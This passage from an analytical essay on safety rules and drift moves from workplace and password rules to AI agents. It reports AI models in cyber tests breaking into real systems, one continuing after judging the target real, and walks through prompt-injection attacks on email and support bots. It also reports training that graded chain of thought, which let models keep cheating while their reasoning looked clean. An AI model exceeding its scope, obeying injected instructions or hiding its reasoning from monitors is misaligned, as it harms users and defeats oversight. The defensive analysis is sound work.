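The design gives some evidence about cause because the same project ran with and without the card. If the card had a strong immediate effect on how people planned their work, planning should have worsened during the ban. But this was one project, the researchers relied on observation and interviews, and habits formed while the card was enforced could have carried over into a ban. They also studied behaviour rather than accident rates, which would have needed far more workers. Havinga and colleagues answer "emphatically in the negative" when asking whether Take 5 improves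 safety. Their evidence justifies doubting the card, especially as they made similar observations at other Australian sites, but it can't rule out a small benefit.

### The oil industry's Life-Saving Rules

Oil and gas companies have tried more specific instructions. Their international association, IOGP, publishes Life-Saving Rules about activities that often kill workers, such as driving, lifting and working at height. The current version has nine rules, down from 18. IOGP (2023) says the new set covers a similar scope and that it simplified the rules so that more companies would adopt them. In *Data driven update to industry Life-Saving Rules*, Carvalho describes them as "I statements", simple actions that give a worker a final chance to prevent a death. One of them is "I always wear a seatbelt".

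The seat belt rule is much closer to a commitment to a specific action than "zero harm" is, since a passenger can see whether the driver has fastened his belt. It also partly answers Deming's objection that slogans ask workers for results they can't control, because a driver can choose to wear a belt if the company supplies a vehicle with working ones. Carvalho says the rules should complement a company's safety management, not replace it.

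The main evidence for the rules is a count of the deaths and fatal incidents related to them. IOGP's *Life-Saving Rules* states that 376 people died between 2008 and 2017 in incidents that following one of the rules might have prevented. SPE's *IOGP Safety Report Shows Reduction in Fatal Accidents* reports that at least 23 of the 27 fatal incidents in 2018, or 85%, related to the rules.

These counts show that the rules address the right hazards, but not that introducing the rules saves lives. Suppose the rules cover 85% of fatal incidents. If a campaign to promote them prevented one in ten of those, fatal incidents would fall by 8.5%. If the campaign changed nobody's behaviour, fatal incidents wouldn't fall at all, yet an analyst reading the accident reports would still find that the rules covered about 85% of them.

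The counts may even be evidence against the third premise. JPT's *Safety It's All About Us*, an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, attributes more than 70% of the industry's deaths in 2015 to a failure to follow the rules. IOGP had published the earlier version by then, so either many companies had not adopted it or their workers did not follow it. A shorter list solves the second problem only if workers broke the rules because they couldn't remember them.

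JPT also reports that deaths at Shell have fallen by 75% since the company introduced its own rules in 2009. There is no comparison group, however, and deaths across the industry had also been falling for several years before they rose in 2015, so some of Shell's improvement might have happened anyway. A company with many sites could get better evidence by introducing the rules site by site in random order and comparing serious incidents at the sites that have them with those at the sites still waiting.

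### AI tests that were not sealed off

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' computers. Anthropic describes its own cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company tests how well its models can attack computer systems by asking them to find a hidden piece of information in an invented network. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments.

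Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The earliest was in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Only about one run in 23,500 was affected, so the people running the tests had little chance of finding the problem in the results they normally looked at.

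Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. The open connection supports that explanation, though the company has an interest in blaming the set-up rather than its product. The explanation doesn't fully fit the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved. In all four of its runs, it identified the target as real in its written reasoning and carried on. A newer model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

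Anthropic's account doesn't support calling this practical drift, even though everyone accepted that the tests should be sealed off and they weren't. It describes no written procedure that staff once followed to check the isolation and later neglected. It also gives no sign that cost or workload led anyone to skip a check, as Rasmussen's model would predict. Vaughan's explanation doesn't fit either, because nobody had examined a warning and accepted it; the evidence was in the logs, but nobody had looked at it closely enough.

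Snook's theory comes closest to explaining the incidents, because the two organisations had different understandings of one system and the difference mattered only when a model found the connection. But that difference may have existed from the start. Without evidence that the two firms once agreed and later diverged, the incidents support only the conclusion that a configuration error went unchecked.

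Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the tests live, could have exposed the problem sooner. It also admits that its instructions set no limits on where the model could look. The instructions described the environment incorrectly and did not define the scope of the task. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept the model off the internet, which is plausible but untested.

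According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's own models went through a connection that was already open. Inspecting the network settings could have revealed that connection, but might well have missed the flaw in OpenAI's environment.

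The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, points out that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. Evidence of drift would have to come from older records, such as logs showing that checks of the test environments became less frequent as the number of tests grew. When Anthropic published its account, it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the transcripts, which could show what the models did, but to find out whether anyone had stopped checking the connections, a reviewer would also need the two firms' maintenance records and the messages between their staff.

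## The Rule of Two for AI agents, traced from its sources

The Agents Rule of Two is a short safety rule for developers who connect AI agents to mailboxes and order systems. Meta published it on October 31, 2025. Anyone can still read the texts it drew on, its original wording, an early correction and many restatements, and use them to check the fourth premise, that a short rule still means the same after it has spread.

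Meta wrote the rule to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an agent reads text from an untrusted source and treats it as instructions. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any email as one long text, and can't reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. If a stranger emails someone's AI assistant and tells it to forward every password-reset message, the assistant may do it.

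### How readers guessed the wrong meaning

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for a weakness that other people had already found. He named it after SQL injection, in which a carelessly written website builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types, so a visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, gives the example of a translation app that puts "Translate the following into French" in front of the user's text. If the user types an instruction to ignore that and talk like a pirate, the model may well follow it.

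People who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that "prompt injection" meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot. Willison calls that jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into doing something embarrassing, such as giving out a recipe for napalm. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he writes that developers who confuse the two often ignore prompt injection, because they don't think it is their problem if a model embarrasses the company that made it. The retailer's developer might then connect her agent to the mailbox without protecting the agent from what strangers write in their emails.

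Prompt injection is easy to mistake for jailbreaking because the two attacks overlap. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* illustrates the term with a student who told Microsoft's Bing Chat to ignore its previous instructions and got it to reveal them. This resembles jailbreaking because the user types the attack, but the user also types it in Willison's translation example of prompt injection. *AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on defending agents, distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read later, such as a web page or an email.

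In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a different mistake. He says many people with experience in web security assume prompt injection is like SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database handle commands and data separately. A language model doesn't separate them, so he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and he warns against products that claim to stop it.

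Even Willison has applied the term "prompt injection" too widely. His running collection, *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* (2026), includes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code in which the agent ran code that loaded a malicious file from a downloaded archive. A reader pointed out that the agent had never followed an attacker's instructions, and Willison agreed and added a correction.

### A name that nobody can guess

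In June 2025, Willison coined "lethal trifecta" for three features that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Researchers at Invariant Labs had demonstrated the danger on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They posted a public request for more recognition of a project's author, adding that he did not care about privacy. An AI agent with access to his private projects then described them, including one about his plans to move to South America, in a public document. Removing any one of the three features would have prevented the leak.

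Willison chose the name "lethal trifecta" because his experience with "prompt injection" had led him to conclude that people don't look up a new term if they think they can guess its meaning. Nobody can guess the three parts of a lethal trifecta from the name, so he hoped people would search for his description.

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article by McKerchar of the security company Sophos, credits Willison and lists the same three parts he does. But *Enterprise AI Agent Security*, from the data software company Databricks, gives the third part as "external actions", which covers much more than sending data out.

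An Anthropic employee stretched the term further in August 2026. After the company reported that Claude Code had resisted every attack in a prompt injection test, he said it should have called the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison had advised against combining the three features, and an agent that resists attacks can still have all of them.

These examples can't show whether people misread "lethal trifecta" less often than "prompt injection". A developer who never looks up an unguessable name also learns nothing from it, whereas "Rule of Two" at least suggests counting something. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary that shares its title with Meta's post, prefers Meta's name as "more down to earth".

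### Three versions side by side

Meta took its rule's name and form from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's 2019 document *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a small mistake can corrupt the computer's memory, which may let an attacker take control. Code with high privilege can do anything the person at the computer can. As of March 2019, all but about five of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were obviously due to memory corruption.

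| | Chromium's Rule of 2 | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Untrustworthy inputs | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| What an attacker could reach | High privilege | Private data | Sensitive systems or private data |
| The third property | Unsafe programming language | External communication | Changing state or communicating externally |
| Main harm it addresses | Attackers exploiting memory bugs | Theft of private data | The worst results of prompt injection, including theft and unwanted actions |

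The trifecta did not come from Chromium's rule. Willison (2025) writes in *Chromium Docs* that Alex Russell pointed out the similarity to him that August, two months after Willison had named the trifecta. Meta credited both the trifecta and Chromium's rule as inspirations.

Meta's most important addition was "change state", which means altering something, such as deleting a file or issuing a refund. The trifecta covers only data theft, so it doesn't cover an attacker who persuades the retailer's agent to send him $9,000 without stealing any customer records. Meta also widened "private data" to include sensitive systems, so access to the refund system counts even if the agent can't see anyone's address.

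The rule became much harder to follow when it moved from browsers to agents. Chromium's programmers can often rewrite code in a safer language without changing what the browser does. For an agent, the unsafe part is the language model, and no safe version exists. People want agents to have all three of Meta's properties, so removing one makes the agent less useful.

Chromium's security team generally refuses new code with all three properties. Its page on the rule defines each property, lists exceptions and states that some existing code breaks the rule. The one-line version in Chromium's *Security rules* bans handling untrustworthy data "in the browser process in an unsafe language". This loses little of the rule's meaning, although the full rule also covers other high-privilege programs.

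### The rule applied to an email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that an agent must have "no more than two" of three properties "within a session" to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection. The limit applies until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse such attacks. A session ends when the agent's context window, the text it is currently working from, is cleared. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

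Meta's three properties are untrustworthy inputs (A), sensitive access (B), and changing state or communicating externally (C). Its example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads and answers email. An attacker sends a spam message instructing the bot to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. A bot with all three properties could follow those instructions, and Meta gives three ways to prevent this.

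With B and C but not A, Email-Bot reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches it. Rebholz (2025), in *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries*, objects that attackers often take over real accounts and write to the victim's contacts. A friend might also innocently forward an email with hidden instructions. Chromium's stricter test for trusting a source requires cryptographic proof that the data came from a business it can trust.

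With A and C but not B, the bot can read and send messages but has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta suggests using a test environment, which removes the danger, but an email assistant that can't open its owner's inbox isn't very useful.

With A and B but not C, Email-Bot can read everything, including spam, but it can send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Rebholz, whose company sells a tool for finding such risks, objects that this shifts the burden to the user. His objection to approval is fair, since Anthropic found that only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command among routine requests. It is weaker against a fixed list of recipients, which doesn't require a new decision for every email. The words "change state" also mean the bot shouldn't delete emails on its own, although Meta's example covers only sending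 them.

Meta sometimes allows an agent to switch between pairs of properties during a session. For example, it might start by browsing the web without sensitive access, then permanently turn off communication before it opens internal systems. A malicious web page could still influence the agent, but the agent could no longer send anything out. The reverse order would be dangerous, because an agent that read private files first would still have their contents in its context window when it went online, even if it could no longer open the files. A developer has to know how the attack works to see why the order matters, since the agent has only two properties at a time in either order.

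The retailer's agent has all three properties if it reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Meta's rule then requires either supervising the refunds or redesigning the agent.

### From "safe" to "lower risk"

Meta illustrated the rule with three overlapping circles, labeling the area where all three met "Danger" and the areas where only two met "Safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule on November 2 because "change state" filled the main gap in his trifecta. But he objected to the diagram because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. He saw no neat solution, since an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

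Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B may write and communicate freely, except with systems that matter to its user's security. A co-author of the post agreed in an online discussion that the label was misleading, and described the rule as a minimum bar rather than a sufficient level of security. Meta replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

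Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection only for developers who understand "sensitive systems" as he does. Suppose the retailer has another agent that reads public product reviews and thanks the reviewers with store credit, but has no access to customer records. A developer who thinks B means only private data would count two properties and let the agent run unsupervised. An attacker could then write a review telling the agent to give him $9,000. On Ayzenberg's reading, the store-credit system is sensitive, so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

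Some copies of the old material did not change when the label was revised. Willison added his objection, Ayzenberg's reply and the new diagram to the post on his website, but the newsletter edition has his praise for the rule without the objection or the reply. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a web page dated November 4, quotes Meta's core wording in full beneath the old diagram, which still labels each pair "Safe". Exact copying avoids rewording, but it also preserves mistakes that the authors have since corrected.

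### What later versions kept

Most people who restated the rule used their own words. Oso, which sells access-control software, explains the rule in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) using the example of a customer-support agent that issues refunds. Pregasen's *Rule of Two Piece* presents the same example in nearly the same order and appears to paraphrase Oso's article. Xano's *Meta's Rule of Two* describes a video for developers who build agents on Xano's platform.

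| Version | Limited to a session? | What the rule is supposed to achieve | Third property | Says the rule is not enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection | Change state or communicate externally | Yes |
| Conffab | Yes | Same as Meta | Same as Meta | No |
| Oso | No | Avoid being "susceptible to a prompt injection attack" | Same as Meta | Yes |
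| Pregasen | No | Avoid the risk of prompt injection attacks | Same as Meta | Yes |
| Rebholz | No | Help engineers design secure agents | Same as Meta | Yes |
| Xano | Partly: "simultaneous access" | "Eliminate the vulnerability" | External communications | No, though it recommends audits |

The list of three properties survived best, much as key phrases survived better than findings in the experiment with medical abstracts. Only Conffab kept the clause limiting the rule to the time before a reliable defence exists. Oso's and Pregasen's versions dropped the same qualifiers, as one would expect if one writer worked from the other's text instead of Meta's. These pages are too few to show how common each change is.

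Without "within a session", the rule is stricter than Meta intended, because it also bans an agent from having all three properties across separate sessions. The stricter version may be reasonable. McKerchar describes attacks that write a false entry into an agent's long-term memory, where it affects every later session. An agent could pick up an attacker's instruction while browsing the web one day, save it, and follow it the next day while handling private email. Each session might appear to follow the rule if the developer didn't count the saved note as untrustworthy input.

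The commentary that preferred Meta's name raises the related question of whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. Meta's definition doesn't settle this. In his one-sentence version of the rule, McKerchar writes "changing state externally", which seems to exclude memory, although his article treats changes to memory as security events.

Dropping "highest impact" changes the rule's purpose. The rule limits what an attacker can do after a prompt injection succeeds, and an agent with two of the three properties can still be injected if it reads untrusted text. Oso says an agent with all three is susceptible to prompt injection, which suggests that an agent with two is not.

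Xano's demonstration shows this more clearly than its promise to eliminate the vulnerability does. The presenter emailed his company's agent and asked it to forward the last three emails. It refused, so he wrote that he had built the system and that it could forward them, and the agent complied. A second check, which sent any draft with a confidence score above 98%, gave this one 100% and called the earlier refusal a "critical error". The presenter then replaced the sending tool with one that saves drafts for a person to review. When he repeated the attack, the agent again produced the requested draft and the check again scored it 100%, but the email was not sent.

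That was a good fix, and it matches Meta's option of letting a person check the draft. The agent still changes state, because it writes to a database, but saving a draft does little harm. However, a developer who thinks the third property covers only "external communications" might also let the agent delete customer records without supervision, since deleting them sends nothing to anyone outside.

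Nagar (2026), in *The Risk Isn't What You Prompt, It's What You Built*, similarly says that the trifecta and the Rule of Two both serve to prevent exfiltration, the theft of data. This description of the Rule of Two leaves out the harm that Meta had added. Databricks' wording of the trifecta includes "external actions", which brings it closer to Meta's rule. People seem to be blending the two ideas, and a developer can no longer tell from the name which harms a writer means.

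Most of these versions did keep a warning that the rule is not enough. Meta's post says it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in a reply. Oso tells readers to add other security measures and describes an agent that deleted a production database with no attacker involved. Rebholz quotes Meta's statement that the rule is not a "finish line". Meta put the rule's limitations under a separate heading, which may have made them easier to find and repeat than a phrase like "within a session".

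### Use and criticism in 2026

Companies have used the rule to organise several protections. Databricks' security team wrote a guide based on it with nine controls, covering access to data, checks on inputs and restrictions on what leaves the system. Such controls can make all three properties less dangerous without removing any of them. That may suit a company whose agents need all three, but a developer could install several controls and still have an agent that is not allowed to act alone under Meta's rule.

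McKerchar thinks many useful agents will need all three properties, because people want an agent that reads their data, understands outside information and takes action. He recommends assuming that an attacker will sometimes fool the model and limiting the damage with controls outside the model. For example, a separate program can use a password on the agent's behalf, so the agent never sees it. He accepts that people will often fail to keep agents to two properties, but he shares Meta's aim of limiting the worst results.

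In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests ChatGPT can use to send data out. Willison welcomed it as a direct way to remove one part of the trifecta. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop ChatGPT from reading malicious instructions or giving a wrong answer because of them. It also restricts some functions, and OpenAI's security chief said it was meant for people at higher risk, so most users will keep the default settings.

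Anthropic's test of Claude Code raised the question of when Meta's rule should stop applying. None of 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against three of Anthropic's newest models with automatic checks switched on. If the attempts were independent, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of about one in 240, and an attacker can try more than 240 times. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they may not have been independent. Willison wanted more confirmation from outside Anthropic. He had earlier described research on 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers kept adjusting their attacks and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

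Anthropic's result is encouraging, but it doesn't show a defence reliable enough to make Meta's rule unnecessary. A developer who has only a short version of the rule wouldn't know that it was meant to apply until a reliable defence existed. She might keep restricting her agent after that point, or drop the rule the first time someone claimed to have defeated prompt injection.

Meta itself seems to have run an agent that broke the rule. Willison reported in June 2026 that hackers had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. The bot had all three properties because it read messages from strangers, had access to the account system and could change accounts. Willison doesn't explain how Meta designed the bot or whether the people responsible knew the rule, so it's unclear from his report why the company's own advice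 failed to prevent this. The hackers didn't need to hide their request inside an email or a web page, and Willison thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection.

Another short rule fits that case better. David C reports a suggestion from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more power than a person has while it is processing that person's text. A stranger has no right to change the email address on someone else's account, so a bot reading the stranger's message shouldn't be able to change it either. The rule would also stop the retailer's agent from granting a refund just because a customer asked for one by email, and the developer wouldn't have to decide what counts as a sensitive system.

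## Ways to keep a rule tied to its purpose

Meta corrected its diagram because a reader noticed a case where the word "safe" was wrong. Most organisations can't count on readers to catch such errors, and researchers have paid little attention to what organisations should do instead. Hale, Heijer and Koornneef (2003) were surprised by how little had been written about choosing safety rules and keeping them appropriate.

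*Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) drew on a review of research since 1986 that contrasted two views of workplace safety rules. In the first, experts set rules in advance as fixed limits, and a worker who departs from them is misbehaving. In the second, rules are working knowledge that workers keep revising as they meet situations nobody planned for.

### Fixed limits and working knowledge

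Fixed limits suit beginners. A new support worker at the retailer can follow "a person approves every refund over $50" on her first day, and an auditor can check whether she did. Hartley, Dainty and colleagues add in *The fog of work* that such rules are useful when breaking them would have extreme consequences. But experts who write rules from a distance tend to add another rule for each exception, so the rule book grows. They may also see no reason to revise a rule until the work changes greatly or somebody gets hurt.

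Workers who revise rules themselves can react sooner. If thieves start asking for refunds of $49, just below the amount that requires a check, an experienced worker may notice and begin to check those too. But her new rule isn't written down, so a beginner can't look it up and an auditor can't see it. Nobody has considered whether it creates a new risk, either.

In *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (2022), Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues describe many such private rules in a Dutch air force squadron of 55 people. They interviewed 12 members and collected 33 situations in which goals like safety, productivity and compliance conflicted. Staff had developed an unofficial routine in 22 of these. For example, requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork, so staff had condensed the necessary information onto one page.

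The researchers judged that 20 of the 22 routines achieved goals that the usual way of working had not. Twelve routines broke a rule. Three of those slightly increased the safety risk, and two reduced it. None of the 22 were in the written rules, and the squadron kept nine of them secret from outsiders, so the rest of the air force could not copy the good ones or stop the risky ones. The researchers chose this squadron because it seemed good at inventing routines, and they relied on its members' own accounts, so the success rate may be lower elsewhere.

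Hale and Borys wanted to combine the two views by making it somebody's regular job to find out how people use a rule and to change it when necessary. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, set out the cycle in nine steps:

1. Monitor how people use the rule and give them feedback.
2. Evaluate how well it works, including the errors, violations and exceptions.
3. Enforce it if it is a good rule.
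4. Keep using it and deal with exceptions as they come up.
5. Redesign or scrap it if it is bad or superfluous.
6. Analyse the hazard again and decide which controls need a rule at all.
7. Write the new rule.
8. Test it, approve it and store it where the organisation can find it.
9. Explain it and train people to use and adapt it.

Evaluation is the most important step for preventing drift. When a manager finds that people are breaking a rule, she has to work out whether the fault lies with them or with the rule. Hale and colleagues want the people who follow the rule to help evaluate and redesign it, because outsiders tend to underestimate how varied even simple work is.

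A company that receives its rules from outside can still monitor and enforce them, but it may lose the power to evaluate and redesign them. Small firms often wait for an inspector to visit, ask what to do and do it. The Mercatus Center, a US research centre, commissioned Hale and colleagues' paper to examine complaints about the burden of regulation, so they had reason to dwell on that burden. Their point still applies to the retailer's developer, who can't revise Meta's Rule of Two. But the rule is voluntary, so her company can write its own version and apply the whole cycle to it.

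Hale and Borys proposed their framework "for testing in the field". The Dutch study shows what can happen without such a cycle, but it doesn't test the cycle. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has adopted a similar process for new rules. The FCA sets outcomes and measures for a rule, monitors them, and may then issue guidance, plan another review or start to revoke the rule. How much it does depends on its other priorities.

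### How NIST revised its password rules

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has slowly taken its password rules through most of this cycle. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that people can't memorise many complicated secrets, so they choose passwords that are easy to guess. Online services responded by introducing composition rules, which require a mix of character types.

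NIST's first guidance, the *Electronic Authentication Guideline* by Burr, Dodson and Polk (2004), centered on limiting the chance that anyone would guess a password during its lifetime. According to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005), that chance could be no more than 1 in 1,024 at the lowest security level and 1 in 16,384 at the next. A service could choose how to meet these limits, whether by requiring passwords that were harder to guess, allowing fewer guesses, or making people change their passwords sooner.

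Suppose a service gives each customer a random six-digit PIN, one of a million possibilities. To keep an attacker's chance of guessing it within 1 in 1,024, the service can allow at most 976 guesses at each PIN. If it allows ten wrong guesses a day, an attacker could make that many in about 98 days, so forcing a change every 90 days would meet the limit. If it allowed only one wrong guess a day, a PIN could last more than two and a half years.

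Yet changing the PIN every 90 days hardly protects the account from guessing. An attacker who makes ten guesses a day for 360 days has about a 0.36% chance of success whether or not the PIN changes. The change satisfies a limit on each PIN's lifetime by shortening that lifetime. It would do more against a thief who already has the PIN, who would lose access at the next change.

Even that benefit depends on the new password being hard to predict from the old one. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this on more than 7,700 university accounts with forced password changes. For about 17% of the accounts, someone who knew an old password could guess a later one within five tries.

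Composition rules had a similar weakness. The 2004 guideline credited them with making passwords stronger, though with many caveats, and organisations turned that into fixed requirements. But people who must include three digits often just add "123" to a weak password, and attackers know this. Large leaks of real passwords later gave researchers much better evidence of such habits than was available in 2004. Burr eventually said he regretted much of what he had done.

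According to Rolling Thunder Security, services "should not" impose composition rules on passwords under the 2017 edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, and "shall not" under the 2025 edition. The change is important because "should not" discourages something without prohibiting it, as the 2025 edition explains. That edition also bans services from requiring periodic password changes, but requires a change if there is evidence that the password has been compromised. The minimum length is 15 characters if the password is the only protection, or eight if the user also needs something like a code from a phone. Services must reject passwords on a list of common or leaked ones and tell the user why.

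This was plainly a revision. NIST (2025) spent almost four years on it, published two drafts and received nearly 6,000 comments. The August 2024 draft now opens with a warning that NIST has withdrawn it and a link to the final version. A developer who finds that draft through a search engine will see that it is out of date, unlike a reader who finds an old copy of Meta's diagram with the label "Safe".

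The old rules have nevertheless persisted since NIST withdrew them. In March 2026, almost nine years after the 2017 edition, Vicente (2026) was still telling teams in *NIST password guidelines* that 90-day changes and composition rules were out of step with NIST. This may be partly because the rules are software settings. Netwrix's *NIST password guidelines* explains that companies using Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing staff accounts, need to review those settings and remove the old requirements. Both pages come from software companies that sell to such teams, and neither reports how many organisations still follow the old rules.

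### The rule against grading a model's reasoning

NIST took years to change a rule that had stopped serving its purpose, whereas AI companies unknowingly broke a rule they still support.

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers or a monitoring model can read it for signs of cheating or deception. The rule concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often another language model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Under the rule, the grader may score what the model did but not its chain of thought.

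The rationale is that a score teaches the model to produce what the grader rewards. If the grader marks down reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may only stop mentioning it. Either way, people who read the reasoning will see fewer mentions of cheating, so they can no longer tell whether the model still cheats.

OpenAI tested this in experiments published in 2025. At first, including the monitor's verdict in the score produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. With further training, the model kept cheating, but its written reasoning looked harmless. OpenAI recommended against applying "strong optimization pressure directly" to the reasoning of its most advanced kinds of models, at least until researchers understood the effects better.

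Zvi Mowshowitz gave the rule its best-known name in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, which tells developers never to train a model on what they learn from any method of looking inside its thinking. His rule is broader than OpenAI's advice, because reading the chain of thought is only one such method. It is also stricter, because it forbids even weak pressure. OpenAI's evidence suggests that this makes the rule over-inclusive, but there was good reason to allow no exceptions, because nobody knew how much pressure was too much and a company that guessed wrong might not find out.

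The phrase is alarming and easy to remember, but as with "lethal trifecta," readers can't tell from the words what it refers to. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worried about a different misunderstanding. He thought people were treating "just don't optimize against the CoT" as a panacea. A company can follow the rule perfectly and still have a model whose written reasoning leaves out something important.

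### Breaking the rule by accident

In 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the grader in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It occurred only in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or some science and mathematics.

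An earlier error had exposed a much smaller share of the reasoning, under 0.01%, near the end of Opus 4.6's training. With Claude Opus 4, the company had apparently not made clear whether staff should avoid grading the reasoning at all, so that case may not count as a breach.

A spot check could have caught the larger error, which affected 8% of episodes. If someone had read exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes, the chance of missing the error would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The check would have worked only if the reader knew that the grader wasn't supposed to see the chain of thought. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, which affected 0.01% of episodes. A 95% chance would have required reading about 30,000 episodes.

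The exposure could have affected scores even if the grader was told only to check whether a spreadsheet was correct, which doesn't require seeing the model's thoughts. A language model grader that reads "I'll fake this result" might well give a lower score.

Outside researchers criticised Anthropic's procedures and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the same mistake. But in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the mistake too. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. The company found the breaches by scanning earlier training runs with a new automated system.

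Anthropic blamed technical errors, and OpenAI called its own cases accidental, so neither company's account describes practical drift. Staff could endorse the rule and believe they were following it, because few of them had any reason to read the code that determined whether the grader received the reasoning.

### How much harm it did

A breach of this rule is hard to assess because the possible harm is a loss of evidence. If training had taught a model to leave worrying thoughts out of its reasoning, that reasoning would look as clean to researchers as the reasoning of a model with no such thoughts.

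OpenAI's main measure is monitorability, which it defines as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour that people care about. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests across 24 environments. In some tests, researchers change part of the task, such as by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect from the model's reasoning that the change affected the answer. Other tests check whether the monitor can identify which of a few possible methods the model used, or whether the model cheated.

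OpenAI reported no clear reduction in monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that had received an early draft, examines the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. To check this, OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking.

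OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the experiments did not substantially change the properties OpenAI examined. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for those properties, but noted that others might change sooner, such as how often a model mentions goals it shouldn't have.

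Redwood's reviewer concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry he had felt on learning of the breach. He estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress signs of bad goals. He thought such suppression wouldn't make the current models much more dangerous, but it could hide a warning that researchers would want to see. Later models trained on the affected ones might also learn to do the same.

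He is still unsure about very small effects in a very large training run. The affected grader handled 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In his hypothetical example, 0.1% of those contained a worrying statement and lost marks for it. That would be 1.5 in 100,000 of all attempts, a tenth of the 1.5 in 10,000 stated in the review. It could still be a lot of training, but the public can't work out how much because OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret.

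How convincing the evidence is also depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found the case reasonable if he gave the company the benefit of the doubt where it did not share its evidence, but not convincing if he assumed it was choosing what to report in order to reassure people. Before publishing, OpenAI added answers to his most important questions, which is a practical reason to show such reports to outsiders first.

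OpenAI has kept its policy of aiming to avoid grading the reasoning, and says it is working on better internal processes. Redwood's reviewer hopes that the automated system will prevent a repeat. Anthropic relies less on the chain of thought when it argues that its models are safe, which may partly explain why protecting it was not a higher priority.

### What an automatic check can enforce

The strongest argument for automatic checks is that a program found these breaches after people had missed them across several released models. A program can examine every training run, whereas people get tired or assume that another team has already looked.

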